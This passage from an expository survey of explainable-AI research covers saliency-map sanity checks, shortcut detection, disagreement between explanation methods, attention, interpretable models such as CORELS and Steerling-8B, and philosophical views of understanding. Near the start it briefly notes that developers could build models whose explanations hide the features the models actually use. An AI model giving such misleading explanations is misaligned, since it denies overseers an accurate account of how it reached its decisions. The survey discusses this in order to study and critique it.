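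This highlight is faithful by the usual definition, because the second component received only the word "disappointed". Yet changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg compare the result to an intentional lie that passes for an innocent mistake. The comparison holds even if the model intends nothing, because the training rewards the more acceptable reason over the real one. Developers who intend to mislead can also build models whose explanations hide the features the models use.

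They also tested whether highlights in real systems carry hidden information. For three of these two-part systems, they trained another model to predict the system's decision from only the positions of the highlighted words. On news articles with four possible topics, its predictions were right 35% to 42% of the time, against 25% by chance. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the systems used the positions, only that nothing prevented it.

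According to this later argument, a technically faithful explanation can still mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that an explanation must be faithful and also work the way its readers assume it does. They propose letting the classifier decide from the full text first, then searching for words from which it would reach the same decision. Readers can take those words as evidence for the decision, though not as everything that influenced it.

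### Saliency maps of networks with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a test of faithfulness that needs no human judge. A network stores what it has learnt in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers should greatly change any map that explains the network.

They took Inception v3, then a widely used image classifier, and randomised its weights in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed clearly. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values at each layer as it computes the gradient back to the pixels, produced almost the same map throughout. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the Grad-CAM map.

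With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores became scrambled almost at once, but the outline of a bird was still visible after several steps. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so the input image stays visible in the explanation even when the gradients are meaningless.

In a second test they shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learnt to recognise it.

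They also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. Its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. This strongly supports Jacovi and Goldberg's claim that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, since a picture can highlight the right object while containing no information about the model. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight test and found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified did respond to it.

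It is less clear whether these results discredit Guided Backprop. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the outcome depends on the task. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and similar maps would then be correct. They made images containing both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided Backprop highlighted the relevant object for each, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. It also highlighted the relevant half of pictures that paired, for example, an espresso with a baboon. They show only example images for this, but a few clear successes are enough to refute the claim that the method ignores the model.

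Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, find two faults in the test. First, maps score best when they are least alike before and after randomisation, so maps of pure static score well. Second, the test penalises similarity that a faithful map should keep when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't respond to it either, whether trained or random, so the lake should be dark in both maps.

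Binder and colleagues also covered parts of images in order of their scores and measured how the output changed. Guided Backprop did substantially better on this test than plain gradients and integrated gradients, the reverse of what one would expect from the weight test. Binder and colleagues conclude that nobody should accept or reject a method on the weight test alone. Adebayo and colleagues had offered the weight test as a step towards stricter evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

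### Finding a fault that nobody has pointed out

An explanation method can respond to a model's weights and still not help people find what is wrong with the model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) using *shortcuts*, features that predict the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. They imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

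To create such models, they added a shortcut to the training images of one class: a striped pattern, a blurred background or, in one case, a hospital tag on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as relying on a shortcut if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into the matching class, and as normal if every shortcut moved fewer than 10%.

When the tag was in the image and the model relied on it, the saliency maps marked it. On a scale of visual similarity where 1 means identical, the maps for hand X-rays scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that marks only the tag. But maps of normal models, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for the same images. A bright patch over a tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for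 it.

An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without one, where the maps have no tag to mark. Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps gave no clear warning in that case. They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told some participants that the model might rely on a shortcut. The table gives the median ratings for SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, and for two other kinds of explanation.

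| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Shortcut model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Shortcut model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Test of named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names, gave the shortcut model a median rating below the midpoint. Saliency maps made people more doubtful of the shortcut model, but not enough to reject it. People who saw the maps rated it a point lower than the normal model, which people without explanations did not do.

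Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that the maps contain more information than these results suggest. They point out that the similarity scores are hard to interpret, since in a toy example maps of random noise scored 0.965 against the ideal, close to the 1.000 scored by perfect maps. For each of three shortcuts, they instead trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without, and then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart from their heat maps. On images of simple shapes, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time for models it had not seen, against 50% by chance. It did well above chance even on images without the shortcut, provided they came from the class that the shortcut marked.

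So the maps did reflect the fault, but often in ways that people could not see. The classifier had learnt from 70 models of each kind, with the faulty ones labelled, whereas the engineer with the X-ray model has one model and no labels.

### When explanations disagree

Different methods often explain the same prediction differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly explained models to customers and managers. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One recalled two explanations that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy counted for or against refusing a loan.

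The interviewees cared most about which features ranked highest, their order and whether each pushed the output up or down. Krishna and colleagues turned these into measures, such as the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common, and compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. On news articles, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position for fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and SHAP ranked patches similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, was 0.001.

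These methods measure different things, so disagreement between their explanations does not prove that any of them is unfaithful. The problem is that people treat the scores as if they measured the same thing and then have to choose between them.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for a model that predicted COMPAS risk scores. When participants thought that a pair disagreed, they could pick one explanation or say that it depended. They picked SHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option, and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data, and 32% were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Choosing by intuition amounts to choosing the more plausible explanation, which Jacovi and Goldberg warn against.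 Only two of the 14 participants who met such disagreements in their own work suggested measuring how well each explanation fitted the model.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. People would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, so agreement is not evidence of faithfulness.

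### Explanations of untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the worry about random weights well beyond saliency maps. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run so many statistical tests that some came out positive by chance.

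The paper reproduces this with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and its internal activity was searched for correlations with whether a review was positive or negative. Many correlations passed the usual threshold for significance, and a simple classifier trained on the activity predicted the sentiment better than chance. A standard correction for multiple tests would leave none of the correlations significant. The classifier's success is harder to dismiss, because a random network still passes on some information about the words it receives, but this success does not show that the network computes sentiment.

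The paper recommends running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network as well, and accepting only results that clearly exceed the copy's. This is stricter than checking whether a map changes, because the explanation of the trained network must do better than the explanation of a network that has learned nothing.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* supports putting faithfulness first, but one of its arguments complicates that view. It argues that several incompatible explanations often fit a network equally well, because large networks contain redundant pathways that can each produce the same behaviour. If so, there may be no single true account for an explanation to match. The paper treats explanations as simplified models that people should judge by how well they help predict and control the network, provided that people state which questions each explanation is meant to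 answer.

### Training a model to give plausible explanations

If plausible explanations were a sign of good reasoning, training a model to give them should improve its reasoning. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested this with *explanation-guided learning*, in which developers mark the part of each training image that should matter and reward the model for using it.

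They pasted pictures of clothes onto photographic backgrounds and trained networks to name the garment. They also planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that went with each garment, or a tint over the whole image. In the most extreme version, the shortcut matched the garment 95% of the time. They then tested the networks on images where the shortcut was random, so a network that relied on it would do badly.

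Two of the training methods targeted the explanation, one by penalising saliency outside the garment and the other by rewarding maps that matched its outline. They raised the share of saliency on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Another method instead trained the network on extra images that showed only the garment. This raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, with smaller gains in plausibility.

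The researchers also measured reliance directly by showing the networks the garment alone or the shortcut alone. Training on garment-only images most clearly shifted the networks away from the corner square and strongly matched backgrounds. The two methods that worked on the explanation shifted them less, and less consistently. None of the methods reliably reduced reliance on the tint, which also covers the garment and so remains when the background is removed.

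Dembinsky and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. Their results support Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about incentives, since the training improved the appearance of the explanations much more than the behaviour of the networks. However, the images are artificial, and the training used only one kind of saliency map for guidance. Dembinsky and colleagues also accept that such training can work when the marked regions reflect real causes.

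Faithfulness was not a sign of good reasoning either. Training on garment-only images often lowered the faithfulness scores of the maps for one of the two networks, even when it made the network more accurate and less reliant on the shortcut. Some untreated networks had very faithful maps that highlighted the coloured square.

### Strange explanations of strange models

If a network classifies clothes by a coloured square in the corner of the image, a map that highlights the square accurately shows how a bad model works. A researcher who discards the method because the map looks wrong is rejecting it for revealing a real fault. One participant in Krishna and colleagues' study reasoned this way about an explanation that gave weight only to age and race, taking it as a possible sign of bias in the data.

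In an extreme case, Wang and Wang altered photographs, too slightly for people to notice, so that an untrained VGG-16 network classified 99.96% of them correctly. A trained copy classified 72% of the original photographs correctly. Grad-CAM neatly highlighted the objects for the trained network but not for the untrained one. The untrained network had never learnt what the objects look like, so a neat map of them would have been misleading, even though someone judging by appearance would say that Grad-CAM had failed on that network.

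Those who put faithfulness first can accept this defence of strange explanations, since it is another reason not to judge by plausibility. The point about failed tests is a stronger objection to their view. NeurIPS's *Confronting the Faithfulness Challenge with Post-hoc Model Explanations*, the abstract of a 2023 conference talk, says that evidence consistently shows explanations of large, normally trained networks to be unfaithful. The disputes over Guided Backprop show how hard it is to draw such a general conclusion from particular failures, since a method may fail for one network and work for another, or fail because of a fault in the test.

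Jacovi and Goldberg themselves object to research that merely collects counter-examples. An explanation simplifies the model, so it must lose information, and every method will misdescribe what the model did on some inputs. They expect researchers will probably never find a strictly faithful explanation, and ask instead for ways to measure whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or input.

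## The view that black boxes should be replaced by interpretable models

If no post-hoc explanation is strictly faithful, one alternative to seeking explanations that are faithful enough is to replace black boxes with models that people can read directly, as Rudin proposes. A short list of rules, for example, shows readers the computation itself, so they don't need a separate explanation that might misdescribe it. Rudin recommends such models for high-stakes decisions, such as bail or medical care, and for finding faults in models. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, exempt low-stakes uses such as advertising, and tasks where a person can check the result, such as outlining the chambers of the heart in a scan.

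### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin begins by claiming that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be the same model, and nobody would need the original. Anything simpler must therefore differ from the black box somewhere.

A surrogate that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and someone who reads a single explanation can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones. Rudin concludes that people can't trust such explanations, and therefore can't trust the black box either.

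Even a correct explanation may leave out too much. The earlier maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. Rudin adds that researchers usually print only the map for the correct label. Saliency maps tend to highlight edges, so the maps for every other label may look much the same, and they could look the same even if the network were always wrong. A reader who sees one sensible map will probably trust the method and the network more than is justified.

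Explaining a black box also gives engineers two models to debug. If the explanation of a refused loan gives an absurd reason, the fault may lie in the lender's model or in the explanation, and the engineers have to investigate both. If the lender's model is a rule list, the engineers can read the rules it used to refuse the loan, so an absurd rule is itself the fault.

### Whether an explanation has to be wrong

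The argument that explanations must be wrong works for a simple surrogate of the whole model. Let *f* be the black box and *g* a simple model. If g(x) = f(x) for every input, then *g* can replace *f*, and *f* was needlessly complicated. If no simple model achieves this, then every simple *g* differs from *f* on at least one input.

But an explanation doesn't have to predict every output. "You would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt" is a statement about two inputs, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the model twice. "The model never reads your postcode" may be true of a network with a billion weights. Rudin has shown that a simple explanation of a complex model must be incomplete, but statements like these can be completely true even though they leave out nearly everything about the model.

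Rudin also objects to *counterfactual explanations*, such as the statement about debt. An applicant might qualify for a loan by reducing her debt by $5,000 and increasing her savings by half, or by finding a job that pays $500 more a week. The lender doesn't know which would be easier for her, and she may misjudge it herself until she tries. This is a good reason to doubt that a counterfactual explanation will be useful, but it doesn't make the explanation false.

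The 90% figure is also misleading, though in a way that partly helps Rudin's argument. A user who has both models' outputs for a case can see whether they agree, and can discard the explanation if they don't. This check misses errors in the 90% of cases where the outputs agree, because the surrogate may match the model's output for a reason the model never used. In the earlier lending example, the surrogate "refuse tenants" agreed with the lender's model on every record and gave the wrong reason every time. So a surrogate with 90% output fidelity may give far fewer than 90% correct explanations.

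People who distrust an explanation need not distrust the black box as well, because they may have other grounds for trusting it, such as its results on new cases.

### COMPAS and a list of three rules

COMPAS, the secret tool that ProPublica accused of depending on race, calculates a defendant's risk from more than 130 factors. Rudin, Wang and Coker's *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) partly reconstructed COMPAS and found that it does not seem to be linear in age, although its creator had said it was. After subtracting a curved age component, they no longer needed race to account for the scores.

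Four invented defendants show how a linear surrogate like ProPublica's can turn a curve into an apparent effect of race.

| Group | Age | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 8 |
| A | 60 | 2 |
| B | 40 | 2 |
| B | 40 | 2 |

The scoring rule reads only age. It gives 8 points to a person of 20 and 2 points to anyone of 40 or over. A surrogate that is linear in age and includes the group comes out as

score = 8 − 0.15 × age + 3 (if in group A)

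This formula reproduces all four scores exactly, so its output fidelity is 100% on these records. But it adds three points for membership in group A, which the scoring rule does not use.

The reconstruction does not prove that COMPAS ignores race, and Rudin and colleagues call its dependence on race unclear. Rudin, Wang and Coker also found that a model based on age alone is as unfair as COMPAS by the definition ProPublica chose. People can therefore object to the unequal results whether or not COMPAS uses race.

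According to *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020), later research did not validate ProPublica's findings, but the scandal showed how hard it is to check that a secret score was calculated from correct inputs. If a form has 130 entries and each has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* discusses a Mr Rodríguez, who was denied parole because of such a mistake.

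Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues designed a program called CORELS to produce models that people can check, and describe it in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017). CORELS searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. It can discard large groups of lists without testing each one, and can prove that no other list does better on this measure. For data from Broward County, Florida, it took less than a minute to find the following list, which Rudin prints in full:

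| Rule | Condition | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the person is male and aged 18 to 20 | Arrest within two years |
| 2 | Otherwise, if aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences | Arrest within two years |
| 3 | Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences | Arrest within two years |
| – | Otherwise | No arrest |

Rudin reports that this list and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on the Broward County data. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) found that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. It also did no better than a linear formula with two features, age and the number of previous convictions. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time and the formula about 67%.

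Anyone can see the objectionable parts of the CORELS list. It predicts that a 19-year-old man with no record will be arrested and that a 19-year-old woman with no record will not, and a defence lawyer can challenge that in court. A judge can also see that the list ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so she knows she has to adjust the prediction when the charge is serious, although she can't tell from the list by how much. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

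COMPAS is weaker evidence for replacing black boxes than it first appears. Experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that it is a black box only because its formula is secret. If so, people could follow the formula once the owner published it, and the model wouldn't need replacing. COMPAS also isn't machine learning, so its tie with CORELS can't show that rule lists match the best machine learning. The other tests in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* are better evidence for that, because rule lists were as accurate as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

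The CORELS list also can't explain a COMPAS score. Two models that are each right about 70% of people can disagree about up to 60% of them, because they may be wrong about different people. A defendant whom a court has already judged with the help of COMPAS therefore needs an explanation of COMPAS itself.

### Whether interpretability costs accuracy

Many people assume that interpretable models are less accurate. Rudin illustrates this belief with a chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which performance falls steadily as explainability rises. The chart has no units and is not based on data.

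Rudin's evidence comes mostly from *tabular data*, where each column, such as age or number of past strokes, means something by itself. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that told entrants to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models were as accurate as the black boxes, and a team that included Rudin won a prize with one.

In another project, Rudin and others tried to predict failures in New York's electricity grid. On a fixed dataset, their algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the models, because this helped them find errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was produced. After several rounds of corrections, the most accurate models were simple ones with few features. Interpretability can increase accuracy in projects like this, but a comparison on a fixed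 dataset would not show that.

Rudin and colleagues say that most algorithms perform about equally well on tabular data, where logistic regression is often hard to beat. They accept that neural networks have the advantage on raw data such as pixels, sound and text, where a single value means little. They argue that interpretable networks can match ordinary ones on images. However, such a network makes only some of its intermediate steps understandable, so it is interpretable in a weaker sense than the CORELS rule list, in which a person can work through every step.

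They also accept that *sparsity*, the use of few features or rules, nearly always reduces accuracy, especially in very small models. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) measured this loss in models that predict the average test scores of schools in California. A linear model that used only the percentage of students who qualified for reduced-price lunches left 12.2% of the variation in scores unexplained, while the best linear model left 9.5%. Both models are linear, so the difference comes from using one feature instead of several, not from giving up a black box.

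Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, explain why interpretability may be costly in one case and free in another. They treat it as a restriction on which models a training algorithm may choose. The error rate of the chosen model has two parts:

error = approximation error + estimation error

*Approximation error* is the error of the best model the algorithm is allowed to choose. Restricting the choice of models can raise this error but never lower it. *Estimation error* is the extra error from choosing a worse model because the training data are limited. A restriction often lowers estimation error, because having fewer candidates reduces the risk of choosing one that fits the training data by luck.

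Suppose black boxes have an approximation error of 10% and an estimation error of 5%, while rule lists have 12% and 1%. The rule lists are more accurate, with a total error of 13% against 15%. With a hundred times more data, the standard upper limit on estimation error falls tenfold. If the actual estimation errors fall by as much, the black boxes become more accurate, with a total error of 10.5% against 12.1%.

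Interpretable models are therefore most likely to match black boxes in accuracy when data are scarce, or when a few meaningful features capture most of what anyone can predict, as they seem to for rearrest. They are most likely to be less accurate for images and text, where data are plentiful and the patterns are complicated. Dziugaite and colleagues assume that people decide which models count as interpretable before they see the training data, so their analysis doesn't cover work like the New York project, where reading one model helped the team improve the data for the next.

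The loss in accuracy from using an interpretable model varies by task, so it makes sense to measure it each time. Rudin suggests that governments could ban black boxes from some high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to defend, because it can be justified without assuming what the comparison will show.

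### Sets of equally accurate models

Rudin expects, on theoretical grounds, that an interpretable model will often exist that is about as accurate as the best black box. The *Rashomon set* for a dataset contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. Many different models may fit a finite dataset almost equally well, and the larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to contain an interpretable model. Rudin suspects that Rashomon sets are often large, because very different algorithms, such as random forests and neural networks, often perform similarly on the same data.

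This is a reason to look for an interpretable model, but one may not exist, or it may be impractical to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules of the form "A or B or C", where A, B and C are each a set of conditions joined by "and". If a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, no efficient algorithm can reliably find a good rule of this form, even when one fits the data perfectly. Yet an efficient algorithm can find a much longer and less readable rule that predicts well.

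A large Rashomon set also makes the choice of model partly arbitrary. Two equally accurate rule lists may refuse different applicants for different reasons, just as the two models in the copied-feature example relied on different features. Rudin sees having this choice as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them.

A refused applicant may see this differently, because the lender's list accurately shows her which rule she failed but not why the lender chose it over another list that would have accepted her. Letting experts choose the model also reintroduces plausibility, since they will tend to prefer one that matches what they already believe. The chosen model is a faithful explanation of its own predictions, but it may still be wrong about the world. Rudin herself warns that the variables in a purely predictive model need not be causes of what it predicts.

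### Testing a model instead of understanding it

The philosopher Alex John London doubts that high-stakes decisions need interpretable models. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and that they still don't fully know why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors rely on these drugs because there is evidence that the drugs work. London argues that hospitals should likewise require evidence that a system is accurate and reliable for a particular use. Choosing a less accurate system because people can understand it may harm patients.

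This reply applies only when the interpretable model is less accurate than the black box, and it then depends heavily on whether the accuracy figures can be trusted. Rudin describes a network for detecting pneumonia that had learnt to use the word "portable" on chest X-rays, which indicates the type of machine, not the state of the lungs. Tests on more images from the same hospitals could make such a network look better than it is. Rudin and colleagues also mention a system for in vitro fertilisation whose reported accuracy was too high because the test sample included many obvious cases.

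London could answer that these were poor tests, and that a trial in other hospitals would have exposed the problem. That answer holds if someone runs the trial before patients depend on the system and conditions don't change afterwards. An interpretable model would let a doctor notice the word "portable" without waiting for a failure.

Rudin also says that "even an explainable model" would have revealed the problem, which fits poorly with the rest of the argument. The earlier experiment with hospital tags on X-rays suggests this overestimates explanations, since saliency maps gave no clear warning unless the tag was in the image.

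### Models that are interpretable only in name

Jacovi and Goldberg warn against taking a developer's word that a model is inherently interpretable. This warning applies even when the explanation is part of the computation. In their film-review example, the classifier received only the highlighted word, yet the highlight did not show the influence of the word "Iran".

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns *attention*, a mechanism in most language models. An attention layer gives each position in a text a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of what the network has computed for those positions. Because the weights are part of the computation, many researchers displayed them as heat maps over the words and treated them as explanations.

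Jain and Wallace tested this in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), using networks that read a text word by word. The attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of removing a word. They also found very different weights that left the output almost unchanged. This can happen, for example, when the network has recorded the same numbers at two positions, because weights of 0.9 and 0.1 then give the same average as weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The record for one word can also contain information about its neighbours, so a high weight on "good" in the phrase "not good" doesn't mean that the network didn't use "not".

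Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights for one text at a time and kept the rest of the network fixed, although the two develop together in training. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false. They trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention weights, and a simpler model performed worse with these weights than with the original ones. This suggests that the original weights had captured something real about the words. On some datasets, however, making all the weights equal hardly reduced accuracy, so attention could explain very little there.

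Attention weights therefore describe one step of the computation accurately, but they are an uncertain guide to which words mattered.

Rudin gives the example of an interpretable image network that compares patches of a new photograph with *prototypes*, which are patches it has selected from its training images. It may classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers each resemble a prototype of that species. The network multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up to determine its answer, so the explanation is part of the computation. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from.

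But the similarity scores depend on the layers of an ordinary deep network. A viewer can see which patches the network matched, but not why it scored them as similar. The reason might be the shape of the head or the colour of the background behind it. Rudin's complaint about saliency maps therefore partly applies here too.

### Interpretable language models

Text is a hard test for Rudin's proposal because a single sentence can involve a very wide range of subjects. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They first assembled a library of over 33,000 named concepts and used it to label more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A concept can be as broad as sport or as narrow as ranked-choice ballot counting.

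Just before the output, they added a layer that splits the score of each possible next token into three parts:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The unnamed concepts are patterns that the model learns on its own during training. Each concept contributes separately to the score, and the contributions and the remainder add up to it exactly. SHAP values also add up, but SHAP calculates them afterwards, whereas the model adds these numbers to compute the score. A user can also strengthen or suppress a concept and see how the text changes.

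Madsen and colleagues still score the input words with integrated gradients, a post-hoc method. But Steerling-8B is trained to fill in hidden words, so they can use the symbol for a hidden word as the baseline. This symbol appears throughout the model's training, so it is a more natural stand-in for a missing word than a row of zeros.

The table compares average benchmark scores for Steerling-8B with those of open models of similar size.

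| Version | Steerling-8B | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Before training to follow instructions | 51.6 | 48.2 to 67.3 |
| After training to follow instructions | 33.6 | 27.9 to 55.4 |

The other models average 57.8 in the first comparison and 45.4 in the second, so Steerling-8B is about 11% behind before instruction training and 26% behind after it. Part of this gap is due to computing power rather than interpretability, because the developers of the other models used roughly 2 to 16 times as much to train them.

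Madsen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training smaller models on the same data with and without the concept layer. They report that the layer reduced performance by a small amount, which stayed the same as computing power increased about a thousandfold. The layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. These results are encouraging for larger models, but Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B only with other developers' models, so the layer's effect on performance at that size is extrapolated from the smaller models.

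How much a user can learn from the concepts is also less clear than how well the model scores on benchmarks. In the final model, concepts account for 89% of the total size of the contributions to a score, but this figure includes unnamed concepts. Another language model rated how well each named concept's label matches the words the concept promotes, and gave an average of 3.8 out of 5. Instruction training also made the named and unnamed concepts overlap more. Madsen and colleagues warn that a concept labelled "sports" might also carry hidden information about gender. The concept's contribution to the score would still be exact, but its label would mislead the user about what the model had used.

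They describe inherent interpretability as a guarantee about particular questions, and do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The concept layer shows which concepts raised a word's score, but an ordinary deep network still determines which concepts are present. A person with the CORELS list can work out its prediction for any defendant, but nobody can do the same for Steerling-8B's next sentence.

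## The view that an unfaithful explanation can still give understanding

Nobody can work through all the arithmetic in a large neural network, so anyone who wants to understand one must rely on a simpler account, which will be wrong in places. Some philosophers think an account with such errors can still give understanding, because scientists have long understood the world through theories they know to be false.

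### Understanding instead of true explanation

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, starts from the traditional requirement in the philosophy of science that an explanation must be true. For example, the old theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston does not explain fire, because phlogiston does not exist. Páez argues that by this standard nobody can explain a particular output of a black box, since nobody can trace the output through the millions of values inside. He proposes that researchers aim instead for understanding, which does not require every statement to be true.

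One of Páez's examples is a subway map. It changes the distances between stations and the course of the tunnels to make it easier to use, but it must show the right lines, stations and intersections. Páez borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "true enough" for a representation whose errors don't matter for the purpose at hand, as when someone uses a subway map to change trains rather than to dig a new tunnel.

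Many philosophers are stricter about understanding *why* something happened. In Duncan Pritchard's example, a man believes that vandals burned down his house when the cause was faulty wiring, so he doesn't understand why it burned down. Páez replies that an engineer can use Newtonian physics to find out why a bridge collapsed, even though Newton's theory is strictly false.

Both examples are convincing, and they are compatible with each other. The engineer can still identify the part that failed using a theory that is very slightly wrong about every force, whereas the homeowner has the wrong cause. A surrogate model can be wrong in either way. In the earlier lending example, the surrogate "refuse tenants" resembles the homeowner's belief, because its stated cause played no part in the lender's decisions.

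Páez defends only some post-hoc methods. He thinks LIME and saliency maps give only *functional understanding*, a grasp of which inputs go with which outputs but not of how the model gets from one to the other. He compares relying on this to trusting an oracle, since the pattern may fail on new kinds of data. He prefers surrogates that imitate the whole model, such as short decision trees, provided they are as faithful as possible and have clearly stated limits. In a later paper, *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, he calls local methods "a very imperfect tool".

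His criticism also seems to apply to a surrogate of the whole model. A decision tree fitted to a model's outputs also records only which inputs go with which outputs, though over a wider range of inputs. One of Páez's examples is a tree that researchers extracted from a black box for predicting diabetes. People who used the tree answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly than people who used a list of rules. This shows that they could read the tree, but not that the black box worked like it.

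In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) also compare surrogates to scientific models but hesitate to call them explanations. They describe a surrogate as a "do it yourself kit" for producing explanations. A loan officer with a surrogate of the lender's model can work out for herself what would happen if an applicant earned more or owed less.

A surrogate model is reliable only for people who know where it is accurate, where it fails and where nobody has checked. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of someone who identifies a creature as a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If she learns that it has three wings, she will assume it is a bee that has lost one, but if it has two, she may decide it is a fly. No single weight for "number of wings" is right for both changes, so a linear surrogate will predict the effect of at least one of them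 poorly.

An expert may know this about a surrogate, but a refused loan applicant usually doesn't. Mittelstadt and colleagues favour giving her counterfactual statements, which the lender can compute exactly from the real model. Páez also compares surrogates to scientific models, but he counts the resemblance in their favour because he thinks true explanations are out of reach.

### The rationalisation objection

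In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods give doctors only "ersatz understanding". The reasons these methods give may not be the model's actual reasons, or even causally related to them, so doctors think they understand the model better when they don't. Babic and colleagues accept that such approximations may help researchers generate hypotheses to test, but they object to regulators requiring explanations before a company can sell a medical device.

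Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the rationalisation objection and restates it in what he considers its strongest form:

1. A method such as LIME explains a black box with a second model, which computes a different function.
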